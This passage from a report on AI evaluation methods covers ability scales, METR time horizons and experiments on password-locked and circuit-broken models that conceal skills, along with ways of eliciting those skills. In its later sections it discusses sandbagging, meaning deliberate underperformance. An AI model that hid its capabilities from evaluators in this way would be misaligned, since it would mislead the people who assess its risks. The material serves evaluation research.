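1. Subtract the difficulty of getting to the reward (its distance, plus something extra if it is behind the agent) from the agent's navigation ability, and adjust for its preferred side.
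2. Put the result through a logistic function to get the chance that the agent navigates well enough.
3. Do the same for sight, subtracting the smallness of the reward from the agent's visual ability.
4. Multiply the two chances, then allow for noise.

Burden and colleagues multiply because neither ability can make up for a lack of the other. An agent that can't see the reward gains nothing from being good at moving around. With an average instead of a product, a blind but agile agent would appear to have a fair chance of success.

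This example uses an invented agent with a navigation ability of 4 and a visual ability of 1, and leaves out its preferred side and the noise.

| Task | Navigation | Sight | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | σ(4 − 2) = 88% | σ(1 − 1) = 50% | 44% |
| Same reward, moved closer | σ(4 − 1) = 95% | σ(1 − 1) = 50% | 48% |
| Larger reward, same place | σ(4 − 2) = 88% | σ(1 − 0) = 73% | 64% |

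Enlarging the reward should make this agent more likely to succeed, and shrinking it should do the opposite. Neither conclusion could be drawn from the agent's average score over the 69 tasks.

The researchers don't know an agent's abilities in advance, so they infer them from its results. A failure to reach a small, distant reward could come from poor sight or poor navigation. If the same agent reaches large rewards at the same distance, poor sight is the better explanation. The statistical software does this for all 69 tasks at once. It starts with almost no assumptions about the agent's abilities and calculates which values would make its successes and failures likely.

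Agents ranged from ice-play, which succeeded 4% of the time and had abilities close to zero, to Trrrr, which succeeded 99% of the time and reached the top of both scales. The two abilities tended to rise together, but some agents in the middle were noticeably better at one than the other. The scales use the units of the tasks, so an agent's score doesn't depend on the other entrants, but the tasks limit how high a score can go. For example, the navigation scale stops at 5.3 because no task demanded more, so Trrrr's result doesn't show how much further it could have travelled.

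A measurement layout also needs a domain expert to choose the features, decide which abilities matter, and decide whether one ability can make up for another. That is manageable for an arena with one reward in it. But a general-purpose language model gets questions about chemistry, contracts and train timetables, and making a new layout for each subject is impractical.

### Eighteen scales for any question

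Several of the same researchers later developed ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which uses one set of scales for every question. *Nature* published the work in April 2026, but the results here come from the 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues). The scales fall into three groups.

| Group | What the scales cover |
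|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11 scales) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; forming concepts and abstractions; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5 scales) | Natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; formal sciences; applied sciences; everyday life |
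| Other sources of difficulty (2 scales) | Atypicality, which is how unlikely it is that the question, or one like it, has appeared before; volume, which is based on how long a competent person would need |

Each scale has a written rubric that describes levels 0 to 5+, with three example questions per level. Level 0 means the question makes no demand on that ability, and 5+ covers level 5 and above. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a classic psychology test in which Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might be at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

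The last two scales keep other kinds of difficulty from distorting the ability estimates. A model may answer a famous question from memory, which makes it look more capable than it is. A test designer can also make a question harder without requiring more mathematical ability, by putting ten easy sums into it and requiring all ten answers to be right. That extra difficulty belongs under volume. A nineteenth number, which Zhou and colleagues call unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

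Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned every question a level on each of the 18 scales. To check these levels, five people applied the rubrics to a sample of the questions. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good. The five then settled on a consensus level for each sampled question, and these levels correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale.

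### Reading an ability off a curve

Once the questions have levels, testers can run a model on all of them and plot its success rate against the level on one scale. But few questions make only one demand, so a model may fail a chemistry question because of the algebra in it. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep only the questions whose level on every other scale is no higher than their level on the scale being plotted. For knowledge of the natural sciences, this left 3,785 of the 16,108 questions.

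ADeLe then fits a logistic curve to the model's success rates and defines the model's ability as the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 on the natural science scale, so it should get about half the questions at that level right, more at level 3, and fewer at level 5.

Llama's average accuracy on those questions was 62%. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the 699 hardest ones 500 times would pull its average below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability of 4.3 would stay the same. Measuring ability on all 18 scales gives an ability profile, which can be compared with the levels of a new question. In one of their examples, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question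 demands 4.

The ability estimates are less reliable at the top of the scale. The best models still succeeded on a substantial share of the level 5 questions, which were too few and too easy to bring their curves down. Zhou and colleagues made every curve fall by adding an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and giving it half of the total weight in the fit. Some models' estimated abilities are above 5, beyond the last real data, so they depend partly on where the researchers put the artificial point. The strongest model they tested, OpenAI's o1, got 84% of all the questions right. Much stronger models have appeared since, and measuring them would require questions at levels 6, 7 and 8, which the scales allow for but this collection lacks.

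### What fifteen models and twenty benchmarks looked like

The levels also show that many benchmarks did not measure well what their developers intended. A Civil Service Examination benchmark, meant to test logical reasoning, also made considerable demands on nearly every other ability, so a low score on it could have many causes. The questions in three benchmarks of reasoning about time covered too narrow a range of difficulty to distinguish good reasoners from very good ones. Only about 300 questions in the whole collection had modelling other minds as their main demand, so the results for that ability are tentative.

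The 15 models came from three families: OpenAI's, Meta's LLaMA, and small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the output of its larger R1. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Models that reason at length before answering did better on the logical and quantitative scales, as one would expect, and also at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. Even a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters showed some of these gains. In both the LLaMA and DeepSeek families, the largest model did little better than the second-largest on any scale.

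The curves also differed in steepness. On the scale for attention and scanning, success dropped sharply around levels 3 and 4, so a question's level on that scale was a good guide to whether a model would succeed. The curves for knowledge of the social sciences were much flatter. Two models can therefore have the same ability on a scale, meaning the same 50% point, while one is reliable on easy questions and the other isn't.

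To predict results on individual questions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program, called an assessor, for each model. The assessor takes a question's 19 numbers and returns the probability that the model will answer correctly. They used a random forest, a standard method that averages the predictions of many simple decision trees. For comparison, they trained one assessor on numerical summaries of the words in each question and another by fine-tuning a small LLaMA model on the full text.

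The table shows two measures, each averaged over the 15 models. Discrimination is the chance that an assessor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted and actual success rates.

| Questions the assessor had to predict | Measure | Demand levels | Word summaries | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
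|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | Discrimination | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| | Calibration error | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Questions from tasks left out of training | Discrimination | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| | Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on the demand levels separated successes from failures as well as the fine-tuned model's did, and their probabilities were more accurate. Training on the levels took 4 seconds on a laptop chip, not counting the one-off work of assigning them, while the fine-tuned model took 300 hours on a data-centre processor. Predicting from a model's average accuracy, the figure usually reported, would score 0.5 for discrimination, because every question would get the same probability.

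The most demanding test left out entire benchmarks. The demand levels still predicted success better than the two alternatives, but their discrimination fell to 0.75 and their calibration error rose to about 0.04. Predictions for the reasoning models worsened the most. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that questions covering more combinations of demands would restore the accuracy. For now, when the assessor compares a success with a failure on an unfamiliar kind of task, it will probably rank the success lower about a quarter of the time.

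### How much the eighteen scales explain

These results are better evidence for the demand levels than for the ability profiles. The random forest learns which combinations of levels lead to failure directly from a model's successes and failures, without using its profile. Zhou and colleagues also report that six of the scales are enough for comparably accurate predictions. The remaining scales may still be useful for explaining a failure, but accurate prediction alone doesn't show that a model has 18 separate abilities. Two of the correlations between scales were above 0.8, both involving the scale for forming concepts and abstractions. When nearly every question that needs one ability also needs another, it is hard to tell which one a model lacks.

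The researchers chose the scales in advance, mostly from human psychology, and this version covers only text. No scale covers operating a computer over many steps or recovering from an error, for instance. The scales can miss a demand, just as a CheckList grid can lack a row. Two questions can then differ in that demand but have identical levels on all 18 scales, and the assessor would give both the same probability of success.

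GPT-4o assigned the demand levels and was also one of the 15 models tested. The assessor based on these levels predicted GPT-4o's results better than any other model's, with a discrimination of 0.88, which could mean that GPT-4o gave high levels to the questions it found hard itself. This is less likely because GPT-4o was also the most predictable model for the other assessors, which never used its levels. A more serious risk is at the top of the scales, where GPT-4o had to rate questions that it may not have been able to answer. Better annotators are now available, but changing the annotator may change the levels, which would make new profiles incomparable with old ones.

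For a map of conditions, the most important limitation is that a profile belongs to a model in a particular set-up. The 18 scales describe the question but not the prompt, tools, scaffold or budget. If testers gave Llama a code interpreter, it would probably succeed at hard calculations more often, so its quantitative ability would appear to rise, even though the calculations would keep the same levels for quantitative reasoning. An assessor trained on results without tools would still predict failure. Similarly, two prompts that differ only in their punctuation should get the same levels, but Sclar and colleagues found that such differences could greatly affect a model's accuracy.

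This is fairly easy to fix, because the levels don't have to be assigned again for each set-up. Testers could run the same questions with and without tools and publish both profiles. Zhou and colleagues also made a smaller version of the collection that gives nearly the same profiles, so each set-up would need less testing. Their comparison of reasoning models with ordinary ones is a partial step towards this, but those models differ in their training as well as in how much they write before answering.

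### METR's single scale: human time

ADeLe's volume scale is based on the logarithm of the time a competent person would need for a task. METR, a research non-profit, bases its best-known measure on human time alone. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the system is expected to succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores them. Each is self-contained, so the human time is closer to what a new employee or a freelancer would need than to what someone familiar with the project would.

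A time horizon measures task length by how long the task takes people, not by how long an AI can work unattended. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR also doesn't count many short tasks as one long task, so a thousand separate one-hour problems are still one-hour tasks. METR's long tasks are ones where each step depends on the last, such as debugging a complicated system in which every repair reveals another fault.

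The statistical model, as a March research note by METR (2026) sets it out, is the item response formula with human time in place of difficulty. If t is the human time for a task, the chance of success is

p(t) = σ(β(log h − log t)) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both from a system's successes and failures on about 230 tasks. The system should succeed with probability p on tasks of length h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which for 80% is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

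The 50% and 80% horizons together determine the curve's slope, and therefore the predicted success at any task length. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour. These figures were wrong because the fitting procedure included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models. METR corrected the error on 3 March, reducing the 50% horizon to 11 hours 59 minutes. The corrected 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, calculated from other figures in METR's note.

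For the original pair, β = ln 4 / ln(14.5/1.05) = 0.53. On a 4-hour task, the formula gives 1 / (1 + (4/14.5)^0.53) = 66%. The table repeats the calculation for the corrected pair and for two further adjustments in the note, which METR regards as very uncertain.

| Estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope β | Success on a 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published, February 2026 | about 14 h 30 min | about 1 h 3 min | 0.53 | 66% |
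| Corrected, March 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.60 | 66% |
| Also adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.77 | 62% |
| Adjusted, using only unpublished tasks | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min | 0.84 | 56% |

The 50% horizon falls by nearly two thirds from the top row to the bottom, while the predicted success rate on a 4-hour task falls by 10 percentage points. The curves stay fairly close together for tasks of up to a few hours because METR had results for many tasks of that length. Far fewer tasks took 12 hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. Someone deciding whether to hand over a 4-hour task would learn more from the whole curve than from the 50% horizon.

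### What 66% means for one task

A predicted success rate of 66% on 4-hour tasks could mean that the model always completes two thirds of them and never completes the rest, or that it has a two-thirds chance on each. METR says the truth is in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people doesn't show which of these groups it falls into.

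High reliability is even harder to predict. With the corrected figures for Opus 4.6, the formula gives a 90% horizon of about 18 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, though the 99% figure is too unreliable to use. In a January list of the method's limitations from METR (2026), one of its developers estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would seem to have a 99% horizon of zero. The same researcher notes that some jobs are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to detect. The 50% horizon is of little use in deciding whether to automate those jobs.

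The formula can also produce perverse results, because one slope has to fit both the easy tasks and the hard ones. A model can get a lower headline score, the 50% horizon, by doing better on short tasks and just as well on long ones. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed at tasks that take a person a few minutes. When METR replaced those failures with successes in the data, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Without the failures, the fitted curve fell more steeply and crossed 50% earlier.

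### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

People differ a lot in how long they take to complete the same task. METR usually times several professionals on a task and averages the successful attempts, but only about 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's estimated true length. Where METR has no usable times, it uses an expert's estimate, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report is the case for 29% of the task lengths in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Human timings are scarcest for tasks about as long as the strongest models' time horizons. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR had them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

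*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to measure how these errors affect the time horizons. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a failed attempt suggests that the task takes longer than the person spent on it. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The rate of progress was much less sensitive, with the horizons' doubling time changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

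Nguyen and Fithian tested whether tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI. They reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, giving each task its own hidden difficulty, as in ordinary item response theory, and compared that difficulty with human time. Overall, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, which supports METR's approach, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model, which allows for this uneven rise, predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's formula did.

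Tasks that take humans the same time can also differ in difficulty for a model, depending on the kind of work. METR found horizons in mathematics fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models saw poorly. The horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world was about 2 minutes. The Animal-AI layout was meant to fix this weakness of a single scale. An hour of programming and an hour of clicking through menus count as the same length, and explaining why a model can do one and fail at the other requires a second ability, sight. In a set of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found that the price, which ought to reflect the hours involved, had no correlation with whether a model succeeded, and the METR researcher who reports this doesn't know why.

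### When a person judges the whole piece of work

All of METR's horizons depend on automatic marking, and METR reports that performance drops substantially under holistic scoring, where people judge the work as a whole. Automatic marking can show that software gives the right outputs in the cases its author thought to test. The people who use it also care whether colleagues can read it, whether it fits with the rest of the project, and whether the documentation explains it, so a model can pass all the tests and still leave hours of work for someone else.

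Automatic marking makes models look better than they are here because it accepts unfinished work, whereas rigid marking on multiple-choice tests made them look worse. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the success condition has changed while the model and the background conditions are the same. Multiplying the time horizon for one success condition by a fixed number won't give the horizon for the other, since the drop presumably depends on the type of work. For example, code that someone will run once and delete needs no documentation.

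Some recent comparisons with real work point the same way. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated 80% horizons with data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam got these horizons by converting scores on a general index of AI capability into METR's units, not from METR's own measurements. The companies' tasks also differ from METR's in much more than how they are marked, so the ratios can't be read as the effect of holistic scoring.

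### The November 2026 estimates

By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the test had too few tasks that the best models couldn't do. METR has since added longer tasks and some that a program can't mark. On the new tasks with checkable answers, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for publicly available models. The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour, and the paper estimates that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

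Comparing the 27 hours with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 requires some caution because the set of tasks changed in between. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the one for an older version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models had not changed. The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. When difficulty is measured in human time, a model's score doesn't depend on the other models in the comparison, but it still depends on the choice of tasks. Even so, changes of this size are small compared with the growth from one hour to 27.

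Progress has been less even on work that requires judgment. In one of the new tasks, METR asked models to design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* report. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that companies train models by rewarding answers that a program can check, and checking is easy in mathematics and coding but hard when the task is to choose a research direction. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on the tasks that are hard to score, but a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks is a poor basis for predicting whether a model can design an experiment, even one that a person could design in an afternoon.

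### The set-up behind a time horizon

METR adapts its testing to each model. Before running the main set of tasks, it tries the model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a scaffold that suits it, and fixes problems that cause spurious failures. Afterwards, staff check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it got any of its successes by cheating. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

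The choice of software can matter a little even after this. When METR moved to a different evaluation system, it compared five models under both systems, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under the old one. A published time horizon therefore describes a model in the best set-up METR found in the time it had. If that set-up leaves an elicitation gap, the fitted curve is too low.

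## Testing elicitation on models with deliberately hidden skills

When a model fails a test, evaluators seldom know whether it lacks the skill or they failed to bring it out. Trying more techniques settles the question only if one of them works. Evaluators also can't tell how often their techniques miss a skill that is there, because they have no models whose true abilities they know.

Researchers can hide a skill by taking a model that is good at a task and training it to do the task badly unless the prompt contains a password. They measure the model's performance with the password, then try to recover that performance without it. If the model scores 20% without the password and 80% with it, and a technique raises the first score to 65%, the technique has recovered 45 of the 60 points, or 75% of the gap.

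### Locking a skill behind a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) introduced this method. The paper considers a model to have a capability if the model shows it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For translating French words, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary isn't. The capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out.

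They made their coding model in three steps:

1. Fine-tune Deepseek-7B-Coder, a model specialised in programming, on solutions written by GPT-4. This gives a strong programmer.
2. Fine-tune Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, to imitate the strong programmer. Its programs are real attempts, but poor ones.
3. Train a fresh copy of Deepseek-7B-Coder to answer like the strong programmer when the password is in the prompt, and like Pythia when it isn't.

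Without the password, the finished model writes code like a weak programmer. Harding and Sharadin's protocol discards outputs that aren't attempts at the task. A tester following it would keep these weak programs and conclude that the model can't code, unless one of the prompts happened to contain the password.

Greenblatt and colleagues also locked models on mathematics problems, on explaining errors in code, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used separate problems for locking a model, unlocking it and measuring the result.

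### How many demonstrations it takes

To unlock the hidden skills, they mainly fine-tuned the models on correct answers, which they call demonstrations. On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than 4. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred, probably because a long answer gives the model more information and is harder to memorise.

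One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so a model that programs after seeing one must already have had the skill. With hundreds of demonstrations, it is harder to tell whether fine-tuning has brought out an existing skill or taught a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives formal definitions to distinguish the two. With a password-locked model, researchers can check whether the skill was already there by giving the model the password.

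Demonstrations of one kind of problem usually unlocked other kinds too, often even when each kind had its own password. This helps evaluators, who may have plenty of harmless problems with good answers but few dangerous ones. However, demonstrations from a subject that was not involved in the locking were not very effective.

Poor demonstrations limited the locked model's performance no matter how many were used. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its own performance with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that their own finding weakens the conclusions anyone can draw from that test. Even good demonstrations can be a poor match for the model. On code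 critiques, fine-tuning on the reference answers never reached the performance with the password. Fine-tuning on the strong model's own answers did, but an evaluator wouldn't have those.

An evaluator who has no good demonstrations but can recognise a right answer can try reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, a program marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64. Such methods recovered most of the hidden skill at coding and critiques, but did worse on mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia-1B rarely solves a problem and so gives training few correct answers to reinforce.

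The starting success rate matters because training can only reinforce right answers that the model produces. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts produces about 32 right answers in the first round. A model that succeeds once in a million has only about a 3% chance of producing any in all 32,000 attempts, however well it performs with the password.

### The Elicitation Game

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared a wider range of techniques. They presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Alongside ordinary password-locked models they made a harder kind, using a method called circuit breaking. On top of the password lock, they trained the model's internal representations, and not only its answers, to differ when the password was missing. They compared these techniques:

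- **Few-shot prompting** puts several correctly answered questions before the real one.
- **Prefilling** writes the first words of the model's reply for it, in a way that commits it to giving the correct answer.
- **Activation steering** alters the numbers inside the model while it works, pushing them in a direction that researchers associate with the behaviour they want.
- **Fine-tuning** changes the model's parameters, as in the 2024 study.

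On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden skill in both kinds of model, but steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques tended to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

Later tests on the same models complicate that advice. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several techniques on the Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. "Base" is the original Mistral, and "instruct" is a version trained to follow instructions. The figures are accuracies in per cent, not shares of the gap. Random guessing on four-option questions would score 25%.

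| Technique | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Adding random noise to the parameters | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

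On the password-locked models, fine-tuning did much worse than either kind of prompting. Its results were also erratic, with a standard deviation of 17 points over five runs for full fine-tuning of the base model. The researchers may have used too few demonstrations. They used four in their main experiments on other models, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that fine-tuning with a different set-up recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap on eleven other password-locked models. Readers can therefore conclude little from a report of failed fine-tuning unless it gives the number and quality of the demonstrations.

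The circuit-broken columns show that a reasonable choice of technique could easily mislead an evaluator. Prefilling raised the base model's score to 61%, but the instruct model's stayed at the level of guessing. An evaluator who had tried only worked examples would have seen scores near 25% for both and might have concluded that neither model knew the material. Combining techniques didn't restore the instruct model's performance either. Niyigaba and colleagues also switched off selected parts of each model while prompting it, which added at most 1.4 points to any prompting result.

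### Why steering failed, and when it works

Le and colleagues examined why steering can fail. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount to a model's internal state in some direction. They instead measured the state's position along that direction when the password is present, and set the position to that value. In one small model, the position was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the position reached roughly +31, about 61% of the way from locked to unlocked, and then rose steeply. Adding 40 to the locked value would bring it only to +12, and an evaluator who saw no improvement there could easily decide that steering doesn't work.

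Le and colleagues' version of steering recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, and 44% on a Google Gemma model. But they used the password to find the unlocked state, and a real evaluator wouldn't have it, so the experiment shows that steering can reach the hidden skill but not that an evaluator would have found it. Without the password, they recovered only about 28% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge.

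Circuit breaking was harder to overcome, and the scoring method affected how hard it looked. On the circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when judged only by which answer letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the real recovery was 35%. Le and colleagues also built their own circuit-broken model. Nothing they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of its gap, so an evaluator without the password would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the skill. With the password, it still answered almost as well as the original model.

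### How far locked skills resemble natural ones

There are few natural cases in which researchers can be sure a model had a skill all along. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Language models that got nested sentences right once they had a few examples are probably another case.

Natural skills may be harder to bring out than locked ones. A locked model can simply check for the password, while a natural failure may depend on the context in much more complicated ways. Researchers also usually train a locked model to be good at the task before they hide the skill, so good answers may be easier to bring out than in an ordinary model. And the weak answers come from a model that had learned to imitate the strong one, which gives reinforcement learning some successes to build on.

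The lock might also be superficial and easy to remove with later fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models that applied sequences of simple functions to lists of four digits. Models that learned the lock from the start of their training took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that learned it afterwards. All of them still unlocked after a small number of demonstrations.

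Le and colleagues give another reason for caution. They fitted a steering direction to models that were suppressing a skill because of an instruction in the prompt, but it recovered almost none of the skill when fine-tuning had hidden it. They did not test naturally hidden skills, so it is unclear whether those resemble either case.

Success on a locked model is thus fairly weak evidence that a technique would find a natural skill. The evidence is especially weak for prompting, since Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their locks resist it. Failure on a plain password lock is more informative. If a technique misses a skill researchers know is there, evaluators shouldn't rely on it alone to show that another model lacks a skill.

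### The UK institute's protocol

Evaluators usually don't know beforehand what a model can do. The AI Security Institute's protocol for elicitation experiments is a checklist for that situation. Researchers establish a baseline so they can tell how much each technique adds. They also decide on a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. They find and fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might improve its performance. They report negative results as well as positive ones, partly so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. Readers can also use the negative results to judge how wide the search was.

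The checklist also requires researchers to avoid data leakage, such as tuning prompts to the items that produce the final score. To keep tuning and scoring apart, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests three sets of items with no overlap, and refers evaluators to the UK protocol for more detail:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2–5 items | Reading the model's answers by hand and experimenting |
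| Tuning | 70–80% of items | Choosing prompts, settings and other elicitation methods |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of items | The final score, after tuning has finished |

With 200 items, this might mean 4 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for evaluation. Evaluating on only 46 items makes the score less precise, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points at a score of 50%. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb because the number of items in a set matters more than its share. Evaluators with thousands of items can keep a larger proportion for the final score. Splitting the items also doesn't correct for differences between them and the real task. Researchers following the UK checklist deal separately with differences between the data they tune on and the data they test on.

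### When a failed test limits the risk

Failing to find a skill is more reassuring when the search was likely to find it if it existed. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and that their techniques would detect it 90% of the time if it were there. If they find nothing, the chance falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. If their techniques would detect it only half the time, the chance falls to 33%. Experiments on locked models can help estimate this detection rate, but only to the extent that the locks resemble whatever may be hiding the skill in the model being tested.

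Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. They think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well. Two of them are that elicitation was adequate and that the test is a valid stand-in for the dangerous task. The second fails if the test is harder than the real task in some irrelevant way, for example by demanding an answer format that an attacker wouldn't need.

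Evaluators also have to search at least as well as users or attackers could, which depends partly on access. In *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK institute asks for a version of the model that hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off safeguards, and permission to fine-tune. Evaluators who can only send prompts to the public product can't rule out much that someone with the model's parameters could do. Their tests are more informative if the developer keeps the parameters secure and offers no fine-tuning, because outsiders then face similar restrictions.

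Fine-tuning requires good demonstrations, and reinforcement learning requires a way to recognise good answers. Both are harder to get when a model may be better than the people testing it. Reinforcement learning is still an option on METR's coding tasks, where models now rival skilled people, because a program can mark the answers. For work that is hard to mark, evaluators may have neither a better example to show the model nor a reliable way to reward it.

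Elicitation techniques improve, so evidence from earlier tests also becomes less reliable. In 2025 steering failed on the multiple-choice models in *The Elicitation Game*, but in 2026 a different form of steering worked on some of them. A company that can withdraw or restrict a model can repeat its tests when better techniques appear. It can't recall published parameters, so the tests it runs before publishing them need to allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

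A model might also underperform deliberately, in which case a low score would say little about what it can do.

Even thorough fine-tuning leaves some conditions untested. Greenblatt and colleagues designed password-locked models to check whether a technique finds abilities that the right prompt could have brought out. They warn that these models may be a poor guide to the harm a model could do with tools or further training, which can extend its abilities. A model that still fails after good fine-tuning may succeed when given a command line and a scaffold that lets it check its work.

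## Changing only the scaffold: a controlled comparison on GAIA

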